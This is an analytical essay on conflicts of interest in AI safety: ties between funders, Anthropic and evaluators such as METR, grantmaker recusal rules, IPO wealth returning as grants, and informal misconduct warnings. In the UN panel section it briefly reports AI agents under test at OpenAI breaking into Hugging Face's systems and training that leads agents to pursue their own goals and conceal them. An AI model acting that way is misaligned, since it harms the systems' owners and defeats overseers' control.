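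- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that had received more than $100 million from it.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew.

Only Robinson and Christiano had served Open Philanthropy, so there are two interlocks on a strict count and five on a loose one. RAND told Politico that it had checked Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, heads the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in 2026.

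The next table lists six people with well-documented ties. METR, the best-known independent evaluator of frontier models, began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), so METR and ARC share a column.

| Person | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | ARC or METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Chief executive, then director of AI strategy | Staff since 2025 | Advised ARC |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser | Trustee, 2023–24 | Founded ARC |
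| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior programme officer | Board member in 2023 | – |
| Zach Robinson | Chief of staff | Trustee from 2023 | – |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher | Staff since 2025 | – |
| Ajeya Cotra | Worked on AI grants | – | METR staff |

Of the six people in the table, Open Philanthropy shares five with Anthropic and three with ARC or METR, while Anthropic shares two with ARC or METR. These people were included because they have ties, so the table can't show what proportion of each organisation's staff have such ties. It also leaves out family ties, such as Cotra's marriage to Christiano.

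A single piece of work sometimes involves several of these ties. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low. Karnofsky and three others wrote its main report. METR wrote the independent review, so its reviewers were judging the work of a man who had advised METR's parent organisation and run one of its funders.

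Open Philanthropy's funding also supported fellows in Congress. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in government. By late 2023, three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics told Politico that such fellows could help write rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening or placing them. In an earlier description of the fellowship, it had mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but had also said that it expected no particular worldview. The fellows clearly had access, but it is much harder to establish what they changed, since they worked under senior aides and the senators made the final decisions.

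### How independent are the evaluators?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting this access. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

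METR's staff were once more modest about their role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that people should not think of METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early tests of them were informal pilots.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

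METR lists the Audacious Project, which is based at the conference organisation TED, as its first large institutional funder. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute and funds run by Longview. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended grants to METR. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Under an earlier rule, which Beth Barnes described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to such donations as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

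METR accepts free use of the labs' models. Gyges argues that this is worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator that accepts it isn't independent, even if it may be ethically reasonable to accept free use while refusing cash. But METR can't test a model without using it, so free use for a test is a weak sign of favour. Free use for general research and engineering, which METR also accepts, looks more like a gift.

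Gyges also says that $10 million of METR's money came from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and suspects an unspoken understanding that METR would get it, but admits there is no proof. A simpler explanation is that METR and RAND were already partners in the project that won the Audacious Project's support. Even without such an understanding, an evaluator can depend on a funder whose money reaches it through another organisation.

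Joe Bak-Coleman looked beyond METR to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum had argued in an open letter, among other things, that frontier companies should rely on meaningfully independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* with an interactive map of ties between the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, with a source for each connection. He used AI extensively to build the map, described it as far from exhaustive and asked readers to report mistakes.

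One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI, was a research fellow at CSET, directed Longview's AI programme and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. His career links five organisations, which makes ten interlocks, one for each pair. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman concludes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

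Anyone can check the individual ties, but the whole map is harder to interpret because it has no comparison group. A similar map of aviation safety would presumably show many engineers who used to work for aircraft manufacturers. Bak-Coleman also notes that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern.

His main concern is whether the public can trust these evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors had funded a charity that then set up the industry's inspectors. The comparison is fair as a point about appearances, but it is less useful for predicting what the evaluators will find. The funders mostly think people underestimate the danger of AI, so they have little reason to want a dangerous model declared safe. Their influence would more plausibly affect which dangers get attention, or which lab gets the benefit of the doubt.

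### What METR's record shows

One reply to these critics is that few people can do the work. Someone who knows how to test a frontier model has usually worked at a lab or alongside people who do. Barnes says that METR has to hire people who might otherwise join the labs. This shortage explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. A large accounting firm can replace an auditor who knows the client, but METR has 35 people and will often have nobody to take an evaluator's place.

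A stronger reply is that METR criticises Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, pointed out that Anthropic's judgement of its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review of Anthropic's August report, based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

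METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

An evaluator that simply wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish these criticisms. Companies could still influence an evaluator in milder ways, one of which METR has described. In early 2026, METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the final report, but could approve or withhold the confidential information in it. Until they gave that approval, they could also drop out without anyone announcing it.

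METR's staff stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and how hard they pushed back on redactions. They sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their main assessment. They also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is some of the best available evidence that a relationship affected an evaluator's work, and METR disclosed it voluntarily. The effect seems modest. It also came from METR's need for access, so hiring evaluators with no friends at the labs wouldn't fix the problem, because they would need access too. A legal right to inspect the labs would help more, because METR wouldn't have to worry about whether the labs would invite it back.

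Publishing more of the evidence would also help. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If outsiders could check an evaluator's reasoning against the same data, they would have less need to know about the evaluator's friendships.

### A UN panel faces the same question

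The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from around the world. The panel's first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Four days after the announcement, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026).

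The brief was critical of OpenAI. The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and warned that current training methods can lead agents to pursue goals of their own and hide what they do. If the ties influenced the panel, they didn't make it lenient. But critics of AI safety's funders would expect a different bias, towards dramatic future dangers and away from present harms, and a harsh brief doesn't rule that out.

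When governments created the UN's AI panel, they left open how it would set its procedures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a body of all its member states that decides on rules such as conflict-of-interest policies. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* reports that the AI panel discloses its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave.

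Ties can accumulate around one respected scientist, such as Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government announced that it would give Mila, the institute he founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because he chairs the report. He then joined the advisory board of Britain's Alignment Project, which funds a project he leads. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, accepts that each arrangement may be proper by itself but objects that nobody has shown who checks how they fit together.

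### Rules for money, friends and partners

Under METR's policy, staff are asked to write down any conflicts of interest among the people working on an assessment and what each person contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR tries to reduce conflicts and promises that its reports will disclose any that remain. Asking how an outsider would react is sensible, but METR's own staff have to guess the answer. Two outsiders who have read about the ties, Bak-Coleman and Gyges, trust METR less.

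Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast generally charges the organisations it works for a market price, as an accounting firm would. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and work that would misrepresent its findings. It also requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to step out of the work when Apollo evaluates that company.

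Apollo's paying clients can take their next contract elsewhere, which gives Apollo a reason to keep them happy. METR avoids this pressure by refusing payment, but it still depends on donors and on the labs' willingness to give it access.

Grantmakers have to manage conflicts of interest that arise from friendships as well as money. In 2020 Oliver Habryka, then a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), posted an unusually detailed draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*.

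| Tie between fund manager and applicant | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| A romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| A substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago, or being a partner's partner | May take part, but the fund must publish the tie if it makes the grant |
| Sharing a home | Same |
| A very close friend or partner of the manager works for the applicant or gets money from them | Same |
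| Close friendship (around four hours a month together) or a significant joint project | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing required |

Under this draft, a fund manager who lived with Hanna could have voted on her grant, as long as the fund publicly disclosed their living arrangement. A separate policy barred managers from deciding on grants to an organisation where they worked, had worked in the past year or sat on the board, unless they were arguing against the grant.

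Several readers found the draft too lax. One thought managers should always recuse themselves when an applicant was a close friend or active collaborator. Another saw little downside to this, because the other managers could still vote, the recused manager could still answer questions, and someone new would have to examine the application properly.

Habryka replied that often only one or two managers knew enough to judge a project, and they were usually the ones with ties to it. The managers were all part-time and could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew from the decision, Habryka expected the grant to fail because no one would argue for it, so projects would lose funding for having got to know a grantmaker.

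He could cite *Hits-based giving* as a precedent, in which Karnofsky had written that Open Philanthropy's staff were sometimes friends with the people best suited to be their advisers and grantees. Karnofsky admitted that this greatly raised the risk of poor judgement, but thought that avoiding such situations too strictly would do more harm. A reader objected that Open Philanthropy answered to a few donors who could ask for private details, while the LTFF's many small donors could see only what it published.

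Recusal does have a real downside in a small field. Lightcone estimates that it loses about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders this way. But Habryka's argument also depends on how the LTFF chose to work. A fund with full-time staff, or even one outside expert, could keep the recused manager's knowledge without counting their vote.

People also disagreed about how explicit the rules should be. The draft used the word "metamour", meaning a partner's partner, defined a substantial relationship as something like more than three dates or two weeks, and mentioned taking drugs together. Some readers thought this would scare off cautious donors and make the LTFF look worse than funds with the same conflicts but vaguer wording. One suggested replacing "romantic and/or sexual" with "intimate". Another pointed out that, with exact thresholds, a manager who disclosed nothing would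 in effect tell a friend that they weren't very close.

Habryka answered that romantic relationships had caused more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, and that the organisations' general policies had done almost nothing about them. This is one person's experience, and he couldn't publish the details. Someone unsure whether to report a relationship that ended eight months ago can still find the answer in his table, but not in a rule about "important social relationships". One reader's compromise was to keep the formal policy short and put the examples in a separate document.

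Explicit rules on personal relationships are less unusual than they were. A September 2025 policy at the AI safety organization Apart Research gives managers 48 hours to report a relationship with someone they supervise. It also lists relationships that staff must disclose, or that require them to recuse themselves, when they hire people or make grants.

### What would show influence?

A tie shows that someone had an opportunity or a motive to favour an organisation. To show that they did, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the tie.

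Medicine has come closest to an answer by comparing large numbers of studies. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. AI safety has far too few evaluations for that, but there are other ways to look for an effect:

- Two teams, one with ties to a lab and one without, could assess the same evidence separately. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm from outside AI safety's social circles, though a firm that sells services to large companies has reasons of its own to be agreeable.
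- An evaluator could publish the draft it sent to a company next to the final version. Readers would then see whether the changes corrected errors or softened criticism.
- Researchers could check whether a funder treated an organisation differently after a shared board member left, especially if the person left for an unrelated reason such as illness.
- A funder could have outsiders score old applications with the names removed, then check whether friends of its staff had received grants with lower scores than strangers needed.

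METR could try something similar with its own work by comparing how hard it pushed back on redactions by each of the four companies it has assessed. It presumably has closer ties to some than to others, so a consistent difference between them would be informative. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison because METR lets companies redact material without always saying so and avoids comparing them in public.

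## AI company wealth returning as grants

Suppose Hanna leaves the evaluator and starts a small nonprofit that studies how Anthropic's models hide their mistakes. Her most promising donor is an Anthropic engineer who became rich when the company went public and wants to give away much of his money. He also helps choose staff for a research team that Hanna would like to join if her nonprofit fails. If she published a report that embarrassed Anthropic, she could lose both a donor and a potential employer. If the report also lowered the share price, he would have less to give to anyone.

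When shares in an AI company rise, the investors and employees who own them give some of the gain to AI safety groups, a few of which study or criticise the same company.

The money for scrutinizing an AI company can also come from a competitor's shares. Stan (2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. That seems right, but a funder with shares in a rival would gain more from a harsh report on OpenAI than from a lenient one.

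### Who owns the shares

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that put the expected value of his investment in the billions. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit.

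A hostile critic on X, Bass (2026), claims that the foundation Good Ventures held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These figures are unconfirmed, and the undisclosed nonprofit that holds the shares may not be Good Ventures. Whichever nonprofit it is, the money it can give away will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price while it keeps the shares.

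Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Reliable figures for his current stake are hard to find.

The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to the company behind its wealth. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026, and can appoint the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

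### Pledges and payments

Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table shows the value of each promised gift at $83 a share, based on figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which takes its estimates of employee giving from TechCrunch.

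| Promised gift | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares, but owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | At least one employee calls their own pledge legally binding | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on what employees pledge | Mostly from spring 2027 |
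| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic says these promises cover roughly 20% of its shares, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The figures in the table add up to about 18%: 8% from the founders, 5% from the fund, and just under 5% from employees and the match.

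The total is sensitive to the share price. Excluding the founders, each $1 change in the price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, close to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026.

AI safety groups may receive little from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI harms. Anthropic will keep doing its AI safety research in-house. Its board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

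Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A founder who had given away nearly everything could therefore still help control the company that their grantees were assessing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits this power because it can appoint most of the board.

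Anthropic has paid out far less. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also pledged $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. Another $150 million is for placing early-career workers at nonprofits, and $200 million is for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Only the $40 million is clearly for the kind of work that AI safety groups do.

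Employees had an earlier chance to raise cash in February 2026, when Anthropic offered to buy up to $6 billion of shares from current and former staff, as Gülen (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*. Fewer of them sold than investors had expected, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026).

### Will donors from one company choose alike?

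A 2026 EA Forum post argued that donations from AI company wealth could unintentionally weaken oversight of Anthropic. Effective altruism made AI safety a priority, some of its members went to work at AI companies, and a few of those companies made them rich. They now donate through advisers and charities that the movement built, and the recipients include groups that assess their employer.

The post predicts that Anthropic's employees will fund similar things because they share a workplace, friends, advisers and an interest in the company's success. They may also gradually adopt Anthropic's view of what AI safety is, which would feel to them like learning. Without anyone telling them what to do, many would then fund groups whose research improves Anthropic's products or whose evaluations support its voluntary safety policy. Few would fund groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to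 building more powerful AI.

In reply to the objection that any community funds what it believes in, the author argues that a group loses its independence once it relies so heavily on certain donors that it couldn't afford to publish a finding that threatened them. This would be true even if the group had never made such a finding, just as an institute that depends on a drug company's money has a problem even when the drugs are good. The comparison is a little loose, because an Anthropic employee gives private money and may disagree with the company.

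A reader pointed out that the selection starts earlier, when Anthropic hires people who already share its outlook. If so, employees might have funded the same groups with money made elsewhere, so similar giving wouldn't prove that Anthropic had influenced them.

Some evidence already suggests that employees' preferences are similar. One employee wrote in 2025 that their donation preferences were "extremely correlated" with those of colleagues who had much larger holdings. Another had spent a lot of time that year helping colleagues plan their taxes and donations. These are only two people, and both wrote on LessWrong, so they may be closer to the AI safety community than most of Anthropic's 5,300 staff.

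In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

Moskovitz's behaviour is some evidence against a strong version of Williams's claim. He stood to gain billions from Anthropic's debut and still warned publicly that the company, and AI in general, was moving too fast for society to control. But he loses little by saying so. A better test would be whether the grantmakers he funds support groups that try to slow Anthropic down.

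### Checking the predictions

The author of the EA Forum post made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on the most powerful AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

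The author would accept being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the funding and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. That could result from growing government budgets, foundations outside effective altruism such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, or conflict-of-interest rules at existing funders that the author might not know about.

The 40% prediction could easily come true. If other funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, donors with Anthropic shares would have to give about $1.2 billion to reach 40%. That is less than 2% of the $66 billion in employees' pledges and matching shares. The result also depends on how Coefficient Giving's large share is counted, since its main donors' fortune includes Anthropic stock. The prediction could also come true while half of the author's test for being wrong is met, for example if Anthropic shares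 supplied 45% of the money and outside sources supplied 55%.

Slow growth at groups that want binding limits would be more informative, but the rules of Anthropic's matching scheme could cause it even if donors liked those groups as much as research charities. According to employees, the company matches gifts to charities, three to one on up to half of an early employee's shares and one to one on up to a quarter of a later employee's. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so groups that mainly lobby don't qualify. An early employee's $1,000 gift can therefore bring a research charity $4,000 but a lobbying group only $1,000.

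The prediction about METR is the weakest because METR refuses donations from frontier lab employees, which could slow its growth regardless of what those employees think of its work.

### Could more donors make the field more independent?

Anthropic's employees could end AI safety's dependence on one main funder. About half of them, roughly 2,600 people, take part in the donation scheme. That is more than twice the number of people who worked full-time in AI safety in 2025. Participants have pledged an average of nearly $8 million each before the match, though early employees probably account for most of the total. If 1% of the pledged and matched shares went to AI safety, the field would receive $660 million, more than Manifund's total for 2025.

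Whether this money helps an unusual project depends on how independently the donors decide. Suppose there are 50 donors, each with a 5% chance of funding the project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 92%. If they instead divide themselves among five advisers, each with a 5% chance of recommending the project, and always follow the advice, the chance falls to 23%. With a single adviser, it is 5%.

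Pollard thinks Coefficient Giving is particularly well placed to handle the new donations. If most employees gave through it, thousands of donors would bring more money but few new opinions. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Employees can also give through Daffy, a company that provides donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants later. An employee could use one to support Hanna without asking any AI safety grantmaker.

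Selling the shares would also weaken the loop, because bad news about Anthropic can't shrink a donor's charitable account once it holds cash instead of Anthropic stock. Most employees will be able to sell from spring 2027, and groups that criticise Anthropic would benefit as much as any others. Selling wouldn't affect friendships at work or the hope of a job at Anthropic, so Hanna's engineer could still take her report personally.

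### Where employees' gifts have gone

Reliable figures on where AI company employees have donated are hard to find. Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so money can stay in them for a long time before it reaches a working charity. An Anthropic employee wrote in 2025 that colleagues had already done some "very substantial" things with their donations, but that most of these were still confidential. Many who had been able to sell shares had used the cash to exercise stock options, hoping to have more to give later.

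The few examples in the news cover a wide range of causes. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The US Treasury secretary said at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

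These examples suggest that donors from Anthropic won't all support the same causes. But the selection argument is about whether they agree about AI safety groups, and the examples don't show that. Checking it would require a list of the groups these donors funded and the groups that asked them for money and didn't get it.

### Should safety staff own shares?

Employees who judge an AI company's safety have a more direct interest in its share price. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He intended to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave the company or see its shares fall, but admitted that owning shares might still distort his incentives.

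A reader asked why he was taking shares at all. If his work led him to think a model was unsafe to train further or release, saying so could cost him a huge sum. The reader thought avoiding this conflict of interest was one of the most basic precautions for such a job.

An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. They said they had never noticed themselves thinking about the share price when they argued for something that would cost the company money. They thought that friends, a secure and prestigious job, and living in Berkeley or San Francisco influenced people's views far more. Another reader objected that people often don't notice what influences them. Someone else accepted that a social circle might be a greater source of bias than shares, but thought this was a reason to guard against both.

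Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. But the shares could pay for large donations, and would also give him security, freedom to choose his next job and money for his family. He decided to accept them for now and keep the option of giving them up.

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal stake in the share price, but it doesn't remove the incentive to protect that price. If delaying an unsafe model would lower the price by 5%, an early employee with $4 million of shares would lose $200,000 without a pledge. If they had pledged half the shares with a three-to-one match, they would personally lose only $100,000, but the $8 million intended for charity, including the match, would shrink by $400,000. An employee who cares more about those charities than about their own wealth would have a stronger reason to avoid the delay than before the pledge.

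Carlsmith also considered what rule would be best for everyone. A company could pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash instead of shares. Paying safety staff less, or expecting them to refuse shares voluntarily, might lead strong researchers to choose other teams. Paying safety staff the full value of their shares in cash avoids that problem, and it seems the best of these options for people who decide whether a model is safe. One commenter saw an advantage in shares, though, because an employee who urges caution may persuade colleagues more easily if that employee will also lose money.

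Cash pay wouldn't remove every financial interest. The employee who said shares hardly mattered also estimated that, without owning any, they would still have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues' much larger holdings would fund the same causes. The same applies outside the company. Hanna has never owned Anthropic shares, but if she expects donations from its employees to cover her nonprofit's salaries next year, she too has a reason to hope the share price stays high.

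## Complaints teams, private warnings and exclusion from events

Hanna's nonprofit is about to hire its first employee. The best candidate has a strong list of papers, but someone once told Hanna over lunch that he had bullied a junior colleague. She can't look this up, because most bullying never reaches a court and the people who saw it may not want their names on a complaint. So she messages two acquaintances to ask what they have heard.

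In a whisper network, acquaintances pass on private warnings about someone who has no chance to answer them. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a more formal channel that takes reports of harmful behaviour among effective altruists. Either can lead to someone losing a job, a grant or a place at a conference, even if no court or employer has investigated their conduct.

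### How traders punished cheats without courts

In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo needed an agent to sell his goods in Sicily. The agent could easily keep some of the money, and courts had trouble finding out what had happened in a distant port. But the merchants wrote to one another constantly, and by Greif's account they all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

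Suppose an agent works for five merchants, and each one's future business is worth 20 to him. He can steal 60 from one of them. If only the victim would drop him, he would end up 40 ahead. If all five would drop him, he would lose 100 in future business and end up 40 worse off, so he stays honest.

Each merchant also had a selfish reason to shun a cheat. An agent whom nobody else would hire had little to lose by stealing again, so an employer would have had to pay him more to keep him honest. Greif describes how merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, after he was accused of embezzlement around 1055. Other historians, notably Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, think the traders relied less on such boycotts, and more on courts, than Greif claims.

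In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that a group can in theory police itself even if its members keep meeting new partners and nobody knows anyone else's history. In this case, a victim of cheating starts cheating others, and people stay honest for fear of setting this off. But one mistake can ruin cooperation for everybody. The group is more stable if each person carries a label showing whether they have broken the rules. Others punish anyone with a bad label for a fixed time, after which the label is cleared. Someone who should punish an offender and doesn't also gets a bad label.

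Kandori's labels are accurate and expire, but a rumour about Hanna's candidate may be wrong and could follow him for years. False rumours hurt innocent people and weaken the deterrent. In the example of the five merchants, suppose rumours cause all of them to drop 90% of cheats but also 40% of honest agents. A cheat can then expect to lose 30 overall (60 − 90) and an honest agent 40, so stealing becomes the better choice.

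### What happens to a report at CEA

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* listed five people on the community health team in late November 2026. Julia Wise, a former social worker, leads the team. She and three colleagues take reports, and the fifth member coordinates projects. One of the newer staff, Jonathan Mannhart, previously designed the system for handling community health problems at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps.

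The team covers effective altruism, so a researcher at a frontier lab who has nothing to do with the movement would normally take a complaint to the company instead. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that the team was considering a shift towards AI safety, where it might investigate concerns about individuals. The team was also considering leaving CEA, but it is still part of the organisation, and its current description of its work doesn't single out AI safety.

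*Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) explains how the team handles a report. The team first asks the person who made the report what they want to happen. If they agree, a team member contacts the accused, describes the complaint and asks for their side. The accuser and the accused usually agree on the basic facts but interpret them differently. The team can then do nothing, talk to the accused about their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events or tell other organisations about the problem. Very rarely, it warns the public.

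Wise also published short, anonymous descriptions of every such case over about a year, roughly 2021. She counts 19, but the list has 20 entries. The table groups them by main outcome.

| Main outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Barred someone from conferences or an online group | 3 |
| Gave a funder information or advice | 3 |
| Talked to the person responsible, sometimes passing on an apology | 3 |
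| Informed or advised group organisers and event hosts | 5 |
| Helped people avoid contact or stay safe | 2 |
| Took no action or declined to help | 4 |

Exclusion was fairly unusual, and two of the three people excluded had several complaints against them. The third had deliberately put someone in physical danger, according to earlier reports that messages appeared to confirm. In one case that led to no action, Wise spoke to both people and concluded that the accuser had, if anything, behaved worse than the accused.

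The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets people who report someone ask for limits on what the team does with the report. They can ask the team not to tell the accused that they came forward, or to do nothing unless someone else complains. They can also ask one staff member not to tell the rest of the team. The team accepts these requests unless there is a serious danger or a legal duty to share the information, or another source is willing to have it passed on. It overrode someone's wishes because of danger once between 2015 and August 2024.

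Confidentiality makes it hard to be fair to the accused. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. His former partner said he had intimidated her during an argument. Later, someone from a place where he used to live said he had a bad reputation in several local groups for being pushy. One of the locals said he had pressured them to let him stay in their home. Nobody wanted Steve to know they had spoken. When he applied to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, Wise told him he couldn't come because of several concerns, which she couldn't describe to him.

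Steve can't deny a story he hasn't heard, or point out that someone has mixed him up with another person. Wise acknowledges that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view of a case a great deal. In a case like Steve's, she often keeps the person out of conferences and may describe the type of concern to a local organiser. She may also advise against giving them some roles, such as running a local group, but she usually doesn't advise against writing or research jobs. So an AI safety researcher in Steve's position would probably keep their job, but would lose some of the chances to meet people that come from living in a hub or going to conferences.

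### When three warnings are really one

It isn't clear how many separate warnings there were about Steve. His bad reputation in several groups might have come from several incidents or from one story that many people repeated. Hanna's hiring decision can show how much the difference matters.

Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%, that a candidate has committed serious misconduct, and that a warning is five times as likely to reach her if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Each independent warning then multiplies the odds by 5.

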